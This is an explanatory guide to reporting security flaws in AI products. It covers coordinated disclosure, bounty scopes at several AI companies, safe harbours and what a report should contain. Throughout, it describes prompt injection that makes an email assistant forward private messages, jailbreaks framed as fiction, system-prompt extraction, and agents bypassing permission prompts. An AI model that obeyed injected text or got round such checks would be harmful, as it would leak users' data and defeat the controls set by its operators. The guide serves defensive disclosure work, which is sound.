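# Reporting vulnerabilities in AI products: the report, the question of responsibility, and the root cause

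## How vulnerability disclosure works and what AI changes

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling a company, and later the public, about a weakness in its product that an attacker could use. In the usual form, called coordinated disclosure, the person who found the weakness tells the vendor privately, allows time for a repair, and then publishes. Software companies and outside researchers developed this practice over about forty years and now also apply it to AI products, such as chatbots, coding assistants, and agents that read a user's email and act on it. Most of the procedure carries over, but AI systems have a few properties, mostly absent from ordinary software, that make it harder to say whether a flaw is real, who is responsible for it, and what would count as fixing it.

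### The parties and the terms

In a hypothetical case, a company sells an assistant that sorts and answers its customers' email. This company, the *integrator*, built the assistant on a language model that another company, the *provider*, trains and runs. A researcher, the *finder*, discovers that text in an email can make the assistant forward a customer's private messages to the sender. The customer is the *user*, and a stranger who exploited the flaw would be the *attacker*. A *coordinator* may also take part. This is a third party, such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, that passes a report to all the vendors it concerns and helps them agree on dates.

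| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | A condition or behaviour of an AI system that breaks a stated or implied rule about its safety or security | A pharmacy's chatbot sometimes gives the wrong maximum dose of a painkiller |
| Vulnerability | A flaw that an attacker can use to cause harm | A shop's chatbot gives a customer's address to anyone who types in an order number |
| Incident | An event in which harm, loss or a breach of rules has already happened | A fraudster has collected addresses from that chatbot and posted false invoices to them |
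| Misuse | Use of a product by its own user for an end that the provider's rules forbid | A restaurant owner has a chatbot write fifty fake reviews |
| Prompt injection | An attack in which the AI obeys text that it reads, such as an email or web page, as if the user had given the instruction | A job applicant hides a line in a CV, and the employer's screening assistant ranks the CV first |
| Jailbreak | A way of prompting a model, by its own user, that gets past the safeguards against forbidden output | A user dresses up a forbidden request as a scene in a novel, and the model answers it |

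Reporting schemes define these terms differently. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes "flaw" the broadest category, whether or not there is an attacker or any harm has occurred yet. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a flaw as unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. It also quotes the CVE catalogue's much narrower definition of a vulnerability, which requires a weakness that someone can exploit, with damage to confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody tampers with data or commands) or availability (the service keeps running). The wrong painkiller dose is a flaw under the first two definitions but not a vulnerability under the third. People who agree on the facts of a case can therefore still disagree about whether the finder has a vulnerability to report.

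Prompt injection and jailbreaks are easy to confuse because both work through wording, but they differ in who attacks whom. In a prompt injection, an outsider attacks the user through the user's own assistant. The user has done nothing wrong and may not notice the attack. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and gets around the provider's rules on what the model may produce. If anyone is harmed, it is a third person. The same phrase can be used for both. It is a jailbreak when a user types it to get past a safeguard, and a prompt injection when it is placed on a web page for somebody else's assistant to read. A report should therefore state who wrote the text and whom the result harms, because this can determine where the report goes. Google lists four kinds of prompt attack, accepts three of them in its vulnerability programme and, as Longpre and colleagues found, directs reports of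 forbidden content to other channels. There is still disagreement about how serious jailbreaks are.

### One disclosure, from discovery to advisory

The finder in the email case first has to decide whether to do anything. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) treats silence as a legitimate choice. If the finder does act, the guide describes the rest of the process as the people involved repeatedly asking two questions, "What should I do with this information?" and "Who else should I tell?" The process ends when the answers are "nothing" and "no one".

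A finder who reports a vulnerability to the integrator, whose name is on the product, wants a repair, usually credit, sometimes money, and some assurance that the integrator will not respond with legal threats. The integrator wants enough detail to repeat the attack, and wants the finder to keep quiet until there is a fix. A vendor can settle much of this beforehand in a published policy. In July 2026 the American agencies CISA and NSA, with counterparts abroad, issued joint guidance on such policies. According to CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release “Best Practices” Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*, the guidance advises vendors to state what a report must contain (a proof of concept and an assessment of impact, for instance), how long the embargo lasts and what credit a researcher can expect. It also advises against blanket secrecy agreements.

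The vendor's staff then triage the report. They check that the behaviour is real, within scope and not already reported, and they estimate how serious it is. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, people who handle reports described a sharp rise in workload from AI-assisted submissions, including duplicates, false positives and findings that an AI tool had made up. Reports of real and serious flaws now compete with many plausible-looking submissions for the staff's limited time. Stig Palmquist, speaking for the volunteers who maintain open-source software, asked for concise reports with only the detail needed to understand and reproduce the problem.

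Someone then has to work out who is responsible for the problem. The integrator may say that the provider's model should never have followed instructions in a stranger's email, and the provider may answer that the integrator let the assistant send email without asking the user. Both can be right, and a finder who has written to only one of them may wait a long time. A coordinator can help by bringing both companies into one conversation and looking for others who have built the same thing.

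While the vendor repairs a vulnerability, the parties' interests conflict. The vendor would like to keep it secret for a long time, but users would be safer with an early warning because they can switch the assistant off immediately. Attackers benefit from every day between discovery and repair, and benefit more if details get out early. The compromise is an embargo with an agreed end.

Disclosure ends with an advisory, a public notice that names the affected product, the effect and the remedy. For example, CERT/CC's *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024) concerns Keras, a widely used toolkit for building AI models. It warned that an attacker could hide code in a model file, pass the file on as a popular model, and have the code run with the same permissions as the application that loaded it. It listed versions before Keras 2.13 as affected. After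 an advisory is published, a patch still protects only those who install it. Customers of the email assistant don't have to install anything, because the company fixes the problem on its own servers.

### Numbers, scores and rewards

CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that began in 1999 and gives each recognised vulnerability an identifying number, so that everyone knows they mean the same one. The non-profit MITRE runs it, and CISA is its sole sponsor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). MITRE authorises other organisations, many of them vendors, to issue numbers within their own field, and it hears disputes. A number shows that a vulnerability exists, but not that it is urgent.

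Most people rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An assessor answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether the attacker needs an account and how much secret data the attack exposes, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. This base score describes the vulnerability in general. How much the vulnerability matters to a particular company also depends on what that company has connected to the product.

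A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay for valid reports. Anthropic takes reports through the bounty platform HackerOne, and OpenAI uses a similar platform, Bugcrowd. Bounties attract finders, but they also make classification matter more, because a vendor may owe nothing for a finding it files as a "content problem" instead of a "vulnerability".

### What AI changes

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a leak in one run and a refusal in the next. If an attack works in 5 per cent of trials, a vendor who tries it ten times has a 60 per cent chance (0.95 to the tenth power) of seeing nothing, and may close the report in good faith as impossible to reproduce. Models are also expected to make some errors. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. A report that it missed one email is almost worthless, and thousands of missed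 emails may require only some new training data, but a description of an easy way to get any email past the filter is valuable. They place behaviour that a developer cannot accept even once at the other extreme. Deciding where a case falls between these extremes takes judgement that people who assess vulnerabilities in ordinary code seldom have to exercise.

There may also be no faulty line of code. Training shapes a model's behaviour, so the remedy may be to retrain the model, change its architecture or narrow its purpose. In *Securing AI*, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) concluded that patches for such vulnerabilities are often only partial and cost money or reduce performance. They expected the burden of protection to move from vendors towards users, which finders and vendors now argue over. They also thought attacks on machine learning were too brittle to be much more than warnings, a judgement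 that is now dated because companies have since given language models access to mailboxes and payment systems. Their observation about partial patches has held up better, though it does not excuse a vendor from every repair. In the email case, the integrator could use ordinary code to require the user's consent before the assistant forwards anything.

It can also be unclear what an AI product was supposed to do. Everyone agrees that a calculator is broken if it gives 5 for 2 + 2, but the standard for a chatbot is often unwritten or too general to settle whether a given output is a flaw. Cattell and colleagues foresee errors on both sides. A finder can assemble examples that look damning but reveal no real flaw, and a vendor can dismiss a valid report by claiming, based on statistics outsiders can't check, that the system is working within its normal limits.

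One flaw can affect many companies' products at once. CERT/CC faced an extreme case when it published a notice that all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors, are vulnerable to inputs designed to fool them. It asked whom it should coordinate with. The method's inventors had deployed nothing, and nobody had a list of the companies that had deployed such classifiers. Language models raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale, since some attacks on one company's model also work on another's, and many products share one model. Recipients do not pass reports on by default, so the finder has to write to each company separately. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads threat analysis at CERT/CC's parent institute, says in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that finders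 tend to spot a problem in one system without checking whether others share it.

Finally, hosted products change without notice. Chatbot users rarely know which version is answering, and once the provider changes it, nobody outside the company can run the old version. A finder who kept no dated records may be unable to show that the flaw existed. The product's name is also too broad to identify the system. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that "Claude" covers several model families, versions and modes, which people reach through a website, a programming interface or another company's product, and that a developer needs these details to find the fault.

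### From software to AI

CERT/CC has coordinated disclosures since 1988, and its staff were among the first to ask whether the process would suit AI. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring and Householder, 2021) used a thought experiment to explore what would follow if machine learning flaws received CVE numbers. Few had by then, and three years later Cattell and colleagues could name two. One concerned an email filter by the security company Proofpoint, whose published scores allowed an outsider to build a copy of the model and study how to evade it. The remedy was to give out less information, which didn't require changing the model. A comparable weakness in the malware detector Cylance led to a CERT/CC notice but no CVE number. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, argues that individual models usually shouldn't receive CVE numbers, because the real vulnerabilities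 are in the frameworks and applications around them. That approach works well for the Keras case, but less well when several applications fail in the same way because of how one model behaves.

In 2023 CERT/CC's parent institute set up a response team for AI security, and in 2024 McIlvenny and her colleague Gregory Touhill presented its early lessons at the RSA security conference. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* (2024) reports their view that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities, that they occur throughout the system, and that existing procedures are mature enough to build on. The two also said that the complexity of AI systems makes diagnosis harder and that the tools for finding vulnerabilities were not yet good enough. These are practitioners' impressions after half a year's work, mostly for defence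 and national security bodies.

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee thought the old procedure needed more than adjustment. In 2024 they proposed "coordinated flaw disclosure" to address the lack of a standard for correct model behaviour. The vendor would state a model's intent and scope in an extended model card, a document that describes what the model is for. The scope would grow when people commonly used the model in ways the vendor had not foreseen, so the vendor could not keep using a narrow card to dismiss reports. An automated process would check whether a reported flaw could be reproduced, and an independent panel would settle disputes. No earlier proposal had addressed the conflict between finders and vendors as directly. But in AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, Cattell says that the paper leaves out the drawbacks mostly because nobody had tested the process, and that parts of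 it were to be tried at a public red-teaming event, where volunteers deliberately attack a model.

In 2025, Longpre and 33 co-authors from machine learning, law, security and the social sciences published a broader call, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. It grew out of a workshop the year before, where participants had asked for standardised flaw reports, disclosure programmes at AI companies and better ways to share what finders learn. Bugcrowd, where one of the co-authors works, also lists standard protections for researchers among the paper's demands. This larger group concentrated on getting the report safely to everyone who needs it, whereas Cattell's group had concentrated on who decides what counts as a flaw. Some members of the larger group have since built FLARE-AI, an online form that can send one report to several recipients, who then judge it for themselves.

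## Before reporting: permission to test, and who should receive the report

Before writing a report, a finder decides which tests to run, given what the company permits, and who should receive the result. Permission comes first because a company's promise of protection usually covers only people who followed its rules while testing.

### What a safe harbour promises

Someone who probes a company's system can get into legal trouble even if they only mean to report what they find. Many companies therefore publish a *safe harbour*, a statement that they regard good-faith research as authorised and will not take legal action over it. Under HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, research is in good faith if the researcher tests only to find, investigate or correct a flaw, takes care to avoid harm, and uses the results mainly to make such systems and their users safer. Research done for extortion doesn't qualify.

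A safe harbour binds only the company that gives it, and prosecutors decide for themselves whether to bring charges. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that it would no longer bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, for good-faith security research. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from the disclosure project disclose.io, that policy does not bind courts, private parties who sue, or the states. British researchers have no statutory defence.

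Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the American policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". A policy about security research may not cover someone who gets a chatbot to give biased or dangerous answers, because they may not have broken into anything.

HackerOne (2026) launched a safe harbour for AI research in January. A company that adopts it promises not to take legal action, grants a limited exemption from terms of service that would forbid the testing, and agrees to support the researcher if a third party brings a claim. The safe harbour covers work such as probing a model's behaviour and getting past its safeguards. New programmes include HackerOne's older safe harbour for ordinary software by default, but a company has to opt in to the AI one. The programme's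 page shows a badge for each one adopted, so a finder who plans to test a chatbot should look for the AI badge. Neither safe harbour changes the programme's scope, so a company can permit a test and still decline to treat the result as a vulnerability.

Some AI companies have their own terms. OpenAI's security bounty rules of July 2024 extended its safe harbour to research on model behaviour, although the bounty itself excluded most reports about it. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, protects people who make a good-faith effort to follow it. Anthropic judges this in its "sole determination", though it says it will generally presume good faith in people who follow its rules. HackerOne argues against this kind of clause because it thinks the company and the researcher should try to agree on what counts as good faith and otherwise look to common practice.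 Anthropic's policy also lists adversarial testing of models among its exclusions, so a researcher who wants to try prompt injection against Claude cannot tell from the text whether the policy protects the test. Anthropic answers such questions by email, and it is better to ask before testing.

Researchers risk losing their accounts as well as being sued. Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes two commitments, a legal one against lawsuits and a technical one against closing the researcher's account. The technical commitment matters because a researcher without an account can't repeat the test. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, AI companies often block safety research through restrictive terms or by suspending researchers who report flaws. The commitments HackerOne announced do not expressly rule out suspension,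 though the exemption from terms of service may make it harder to justify.

### What usually stays outside the promise

The clearest limit on testing concerns other people's accounts. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all tell finders to use only their own. To test the email assistant, the finder can open two accounts, one for the attacker and one for the customer, and fill the customer's mailbox with invented messages. If a phrase from those messages then arrives in the attacker's mailbox, the finder has shown a leak without exposing anyone's real data.

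A test may still expose real data. OpenAI's 2024 rules require the finder to stop, report at once and delete every copy. Anthropic tells finders not to keep such data and to mention any accidental access in the report. Under both rules, the finder can still note the time, the steps and the kind of data that appeared, which is normally enough for the vendor to find the event in its logs.

The promise is also limited to the company's own systems. HackerOne's AI safe harbour applies only to systems that the adopting company owns or controls, and Anthropic's policy excludes third-party systems even when they sit under an Anthropic domain. This causes trouble with AI products because a single test often involves several companies' systems. The integrator may allow an attack on its email assistant, but the attack also runs on the provider's model, and the integrator cannot waive the provider's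 terms. OpenAI (2026) says that anyone testing for risks in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools, must obey the terms of every third party involved. GitHub offers some help by notifying the researcher and obtaining the affected third party's commitment not to sue before it shares the substance of a report with that party.

OpenAI's 2024 rules also ask finders to keep details of a vulnerability private until its security team releases them, which it aims to do within 90 days. Anthropic asks finders not to discuss a vulnerability with third parties until it gives written notice, but says it will never restrict them from reporting similar vulnerabilities in other companies' services. A finder who expects to inform several companies should read these confidentiality clauses before sending the first message, because a promise to one vendor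 can make it harder to warn another.

### How many AI companies accept reports

The finder may discover that there is nobody to write to. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, taken from the market analyst Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories. They searched security.txt files (a standard file in which a website gives its security contact), the main bounty platforms, search engines and each company's own site. They found 168 policy documents, 48 of which mentioned AI vulnerabilities, and used archived copies to trace how those 48 had changed up to August 2025. Piao, Li and Woods (2026) repeated the main figures in a poster for that year's USENIX Security Symposium.

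They found that 36 per cent of the vendors had no reporting channel, 40 per cent ran a bounty, 16 per cent accepted reports without paying, and the rest gave little more than a contact address. Only 18 per cent of the vendors mentioned AI issues. Among the companies that build models, 48 per cent mentioned AI issues and only 8 per cent lacked a channel. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67 per cent offered some form of safe harbour, compared with 18 per cent of the others.

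The researchers also counted how often the policies placed each kind of AI flaw in or out of scope.

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Failure of authorisation (someone does what their account should not allow) | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model or its workings) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning (tampering with training data) | 6 | 1 | 86% |
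| Information disclosure through unexpected behaviour | 7 | 2 | 78% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (the model makes something up) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These numbers are small, and they count statements in policies, not decisions on reports. The 71 per cent for prompt injection means 10 mentions out of 14, and most of the 264 companies had written nothing on the subject. Still, there is a clear pattern in which vendors accept flaws they describe by the security rule broken, such as one customer reading another's data, but disagree about flaws they describe by technique or by the content of an answer.

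Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three groups. *Proactive* vendors (46 companies, 17 per cent) state how they treat AI flaws. Nine of these actively encourage reports, 29 add AI products or flaws to their existing lists, and eight exclude AI issues from the main programme but offer another way to report them. *Silent* vendors (115 companies, 44 per cent) have a reporting channel but no rules on AI. *Restrictive* vendors (103 companies, 39 per cent) mostly have no channel, and only seven expressly refuse AI reports.

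A vendor whose policy does not mention AI vulnerabilities may still fix them. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had no mention of them in its policy, yet it had patched a flaw that let a prompt injection run an attacker's code. A finder in this situation should report under the policy's ordinary rules and describe the harm in ordinary security terms. The classification of vendors' policies also goes out of date quickly. Piao and colleagues placed OpenAI among the vendors with only a side route for AI issues, and in March 2026 OpenAI opened a paid programme for some of these issues.

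### "Inherent to product features"

The study takes its title from the rules of an older Google programme. In its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, Google defines an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when used in an unexpected way. Google contrasts this with a security vulnerability, which is a loophole that the vendor must close. Google writes that abuse risks "are often inherent to product features", so the vendor should usually keep the feature and add protection against large-scale exploitation.

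One of Google's examples is a social network app that lets people import their contacts to see which friends use it. The feature works as intended, but if nothing limits the number of lookups, a spammer can use it to build a large database of users, so the app needs a quota. In another example, Google rewards reports of a technique for getting large numbers of fake Google Maps reviews past its detection, but not complaints that one business seems to have fake ratings.

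Piao and colleagues cite the phrase as an example of how vendors justify putting content safety out of scope, and they infer that vendors are shipping products they admit they can never fix, or at least not directly. Google's page supports a narrower reading. The sentence introduced a programme that paid up to $13,337 for abuse risks, so Google was explaining what kind of remedy to expect, not refusing reports because a risk was inherent. The page did exclude jailbreaks and hallucinations, but the stated reason was that Google's AI products already had a separate channel for them. OpenAI's 2024 rules, which excluded model safety issues as "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", fit the researchers' inference better.

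Both companies want reports that identify something specific they can change. Under its 2026 safety programme, OpenAI may reward a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A finder who can point to a missing limit or request for consent therefore has a much better case than one who sends a collection of bad answers.

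Defining scope this way excludes many problems. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 per cent of the public incidents that Piao and colleagues matched to their vendors, but only 5 per cent of vendors accepted such issues as vulnerabilities. The 41 per cent is probably inflated because the incident database depends heavily on news coverage. The researchers ask vendors only to collect reports of these issues and follow the trends, not to pay for them.

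### The rules at four large companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all accept reports of some flaws that let an attacker obtain a user's data, but their rules on prompt injection differ.

| Company | Prompt injection | Data leaks | Content problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The safety bounty accepts it when an attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent in at least 50% of attempts | The same rule applies when the agent leaks the user's sensitive data; access beyond a user's permissions goes to the security bounty | Separate form; no reward for general jailbreaks |
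| Anthropic | The 2025 policy does not name it, and excludes adversarial testing of models | The policy covers technical flaws in Anthropic's own systems | Separate email address |
| Google | The effect decides: changes to a victim's account or data are in scope | Leaks of sensitive information without the user's approval are in scope | Feedback button inside the product |

Google's current rules date from October 2025, when it moved AI issues from its abuse programme into a dedicated one. Press reports seem to conflict on whether the new programme covers prompt injections. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections and jailbreaks as out-of-scope content issues, while TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* includes prompt injections among the vulnerabilities covered. The most likely explanation is that Google rewards injections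 that alter or leak a victim's data, but not those that only change what the model writes. Its top category, worth up to $20,000, is for attacks that change a victim's account or data "with a clear security impact". The earlier abuse rules similarly accepted injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the state of the account.

Google also has a practical reason for directing content problems to the feedback button instead. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, explain that the button records the model version and the user's context, which the safety teams need to diagnose the problem. An emailed screenshot usually lacks both.

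Anthropic's public bounty covers infrastructure and code and excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Flaws in agents can be hard to place in either group. If Claude obeys hidden text and runs a command on a developer's computer, one person may call it a flaw in the product's code and another a problem with the model's response. Anthropic has paid for findings of this general kind. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that all three companies paid for flaws in AI agents. A finder should therefore not assume that the exclusion of "content issues" rules out every flaw that begins with a prompt.

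Piao and colleagues class Microsoft among the nine companies that actively encourage AI reports, and they say it has a separate severity table for AI and machine learning systems. Microsoft had also made more AI-related changes to its policy than any other vendor in the study, mostly to reward criteria and amounts. The first step for someone who finds a prompt injection or data leak at Microsoft is to look up its effect in the current version of the table, because an older summary of the rules may be wrong about both the rating and the reward.

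OpenAI's 50 per cent threshold is clear but a poor measure of danger. An injected email that succeeds in one attempt out of five falls below the threshold, yet an attacker who sends ten has about an 89 per cent chance that at least one will work, if the attempts are independent. The threshold does spare triage staff from chasing rare behaviour. A finder with a success rate below 50 per cent should report the true figure, show what repeated attempts achieve, and ask OpenAI to consider the case under its clause for flaws with a direct path to harm.

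### Choosing the recipient

The right recipient depends on which component misbehaves and how many companies ship it. The finder needs only a provisional answer at this stage, and can usually reach one by answering these questions in order.

1. **Does the result affect only the person who typed the prompt?** If the model simply gives that person forbidden or false content, the report belongs in the provider's model-safety channel. Jailbreak programmes have their own entry and secrecy terms.
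2. **Would the flaw exist without the model?** If a customer can open another customer's conversation by changing a number in a web address, ordinary code has failed. The report should go to the security address or bounty of the company that runs that code.
3. **Did the model obey text from an outsider?** The finder should write first to the company whose product gave the model access to the data or the power to act. For the email assistant this is the integrator, which can switch off automatic forwarding the same day. If the provider's own product fails in the same way, the provider needs a report too.
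4. **Does the fault lie in a connector or plug-in?** The finder should write to whoever maintains it, and also to the company that offers it to users if that company's rules allow. OpenAI accepts reports about connectors and MCP integrations that attackers can use to cause material harm, as SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* describes.
5. **How many companies have the same flaw?** For two or three, separate reports are manageable, and Anthropic expressly asks for them. If the flaw lies in a shared model or protocol and the finder cannot list everyone who uses it, a coordinator such as CERT/CC is the better first contact. The FLARE-AI form is another option.

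Integrators could make the third question easier to answer. Piao and colleagues recommend that they either forward relevant reports to the model's provider or state which AI services they depend on and where those services take reports. Until integrators do this, the finder often has to guess which model the product uses, and should say that it is a guess. When a finder writes to both the integrator and the provider, each message should mention the other, so that neither company assumes it is the only one able to act.

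Once the finder has chosen a company, the quickest place to look for the reporting address is the company's security.txt file. Anthropic's file links to a HackerOne submission form and the disclosure policy, and has an expiry date. If a company has no security.txt file, policy or bounty page, a coordinator can try to reach it. A coordinator can also help later if a company stops answering.

The finder should check that the channel is still open. In May 2026 Anthropic closed its unpaid disclosure programme to new reports and directed finders to its public bounty. In October Google temporarily stopped taking product vulnerability reports through its programme for open-source software after a surge of automated submissions, many of them invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*).

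### Describing a finding by its effect

A report is more likely to be in scope if it describes what an attacker gains. If the finder in the email case writes, "Your model is vulnerable to prompt injection," a triager may file the report under content issues, because it describes only a technique. The finder could instead describe the same test by writing, "A stranger who sends one email can receive a customer's private messages, and the customer doesn't have to click anything." This version identifies the victim, the data and the missing consent, so it fits Google's rule on leaks and OpenAI's rule on hijacked agents, provided the attack works often enough.

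Using security language is fair if the finder has shown the effect, but misleading if it describes something that did not happen. With AI products, finders can make this mistake in good faith in several ways. A model may make up what looks like a password or a secret file. OpenAI's 2024 rules list such cases as hallucinations, which are out of scope, so the finder must confirm that the secret is real without using it to gain access to anything. ChatGPT's code tool is also designed to run code inside a sandbox, a sealed environment that keeps the code away from other systems. Calling this "remote code execution" is accurate only if the code gets out of the sandbox, and OpenAI asks for technical evidence that it did.

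Hidden instructions are a similar case. Many products begin each conversation with text that tells the model how to behave, and users often extract it. Under its abuse rules, Google accepted such a finding only if the text contained sensitive information. Reporting an extracted list of style instructions as a "confidential data breach" would exaggerate the finding.

The finder also has to check that the limit the attack crossed was meant to be a security limit. In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, requires the user's approval before its file tools read or write outside the folder where it started. Anthropic describes this boundary as a permission prompt and warns that a command the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can. If an approved command changed a file outside the folder, it would be wrong to report a "sandbox escape". But if an outsider's text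 made the agent write there without the prompt appearing, the finder would have a real bypass to report. The operating system enforces the limit on commands only if the user turns on sandboxing, so the report must also state whether it was on.

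## What the report should contain

A vendor's staff can act on a report if they can reproduce the flaw or find the original event in their logs. There is good evidence about which details help developers most with ordinary software. Zimmermann, Premraj and colleagues (2010), in *What Makes a Good Bug Report?*, surveyed experienced developers and bug reporters from the open-source projects Apache, Eclipse and Mozilla, and received 466 responses. The developers clearly rated the steps to reproduce a fault as the most useful item. Incomplete information was their most common complaint and, along with errors in the steps, one of the two worst problems.

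The reporters knew what developers wanted. Their ranking of useful items agreed closely with the developers' ranking (a correlation of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the items they supplied had almost no relation to it. This is probably because the most useful items are also the hardest to provide. The finder of an AI flaw should therefore record those items during the test, before the hosted model changes.

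The AI developers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted need to know the product's version. The developers in the survey, by contrast, thought the version and the operating system mattered fairly little, and one from Mozilla explained that most bugs there appear on every platform.

### What the existing forms ask for

Longpre and colleagues began designing FLARE-AI, the shared reporting form, by comparing 12 reporting systems. OpenAI has two of these, while Anthropic, Google, CERT/CC and CISA have one each. Other organisations run or proposed the remaining six, including MITRE's ATLAS (a catalogue of attacks on AI) and the AI Incident Database. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd has 7 fields, 4 of them required. The ATLAS form has 53 fields, and CISA's form requires 18 to 20, depending on the reporter's answers.

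Even so, most of these forms miss details that triage staff need. They collect only the model's name, or leave the version, access route and reporter's location to a free-text box. Recipients also said they need to know whether a flaw is already public, or soon will be, before they can decide how quickly to act, but only CERT/CC and Google ask about this.

Between June and August 2025 the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI developers, coordinators, bounty platforms and universities. Security researchers tested early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found. The researchers wanted a short form, but the people who receive reports wanted a detailed one. The feedback led to some small changes, such as an "unknown" option for people who couldn't identify the model and would otherwise have had to pick a wrong one.

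FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions. Has the flaw already caused harm? Could someone with bad intent use it? Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic? The first two answers classify the report as an incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard (a condition that may lead to harm), and the form then shows only the questions relevant to that category. The flaw in the email assistant hasn't harmed anyone yet, but an attacker could use it, so it counts as a vulnerability. A "yes" to the third question stops the ordinary submission and brings up guidance on which authorities to contact.

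The form has six required fields, or six to eight according to the paper's appendix. They cover the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kind of impact and the time, though contact details are optional. A finder can fill in up to 30 fields. Steps to reproduce and statistical results are optional, which makes the form usable for ordinary customers. But a report with only the required fields could lack the steps to reproduce, which developers value most, so a finder who can supply them should include them.

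The finished report is a file in JSON, a format of labelled fields that programs can read, or in JSON-LD, which also links the labels to shared definitions. A recipient can load the file into its own tracking system, and FLARE-AI can use the model's name to suggest who else should receive it. These uses depend on accurate entries. In the paper's example report, the system field names GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the description gives its most detailed results for two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. Someone searching that field for either model would not find the report.

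Nobody has measured whether FLARE-AI shortens repair times. Longpre and colleagues leave measuring its effect on reporting rates and triage to future work, and so far their only evidence is experts' reactions to early versions.

### The fields and their uses

The report should open with a one-sentence *claim* that names the attacker, the victim and the result. The first person to read the claim will use it to decide which team should handle the report and how soon someone should read the rest.

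Several fields let the vendor recreate the finder's set-up. The *product* name identifies the team that owns the code. The *model version* lets engineers test the same model or, if it has changed since, compare the old one with the new. The finder should copy the version from the settings page or the data the programming interface returns, and write "unknown" if neither shows it. Asking the chatbot is unreliable because models can get their own names wrong. The *access path* is the website, phone app, programming interface or other company's product through which the finder reached the model. Each path may add its own instructions and filters, so testing through the wrong one can fail to reproduce a real flaw.

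The *region* matters because companies sometimes release a version in one country before another. Some developers also asked for the reporter's country because of their duties under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. The finder lists the mode, connected tools, memory and permissions under *settings*, and marks everything that differs from the default. A flaw that appears with default settings affects more people, and the vendor cannot easily blame it on the user's choices. The *date and time*, with a time zone and a conversation identifier if the product shows one, let the vendor find the exact exchange in its logs. Finding that exchange may be the only way to confirm a report once the model has changed.

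The *steps* should start from a new account and include everything a stranger would have to do. The *full input and output* should be attached as text files, because screenshots cut off long answers and engineers cannot search or copy the text in them. The vendor may also notice something in the complete text that the finder overlooked, such as an error message just before the leak.

The *expected behaviour* needs a source, because the vendor may otherwise treat the report as a complaint about the product's design. The best source is the vendor's own words, such as a promise on a help page that the assistant asks before it sends anything. If the vendor has published nothing relevant, the finder can appeal to an ordinary expectation, such as that strangers cannot read a customer's mail, and state that it is not the vendor's promise. FLARE-AI calls its field for broken rules "potential policy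 violations". An earlier version left out "potential", and the people consulted thought this sounded as if the reporter were admitting to wrongdoing.

Under *effect*, the finder should separate what happened in the test from what might happen in a real attack. In FLARE-AI, the finder reports severity for individuals and for society separately, because some flaws, such as a model's tendency to flatter its users, may do little harm to one person but a lot across a population. A related field covers *who could exploit the flaw*, what access they would need, and what the victim would have to do. The vendor needs these answers to calculate a CVSS score, though some jailbreak programmes use their own severity scales.

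The list of *other products affected* should include the result for each product the finder tested and any untested products that probably share the fault. The *public status* covers whether anyone has published the flaw, who else knows about it and when the finder hopes to publish. If the details are already on social media, the vendor may switch off a feature that day instead of waiting for a complete repair.

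A finder may also have a theory about the root cause or about why the provider is responsible. Each theory should have its own paragraph, so that a mistake in it doesn't cast doubt on the observations.

### When the behaviour varies
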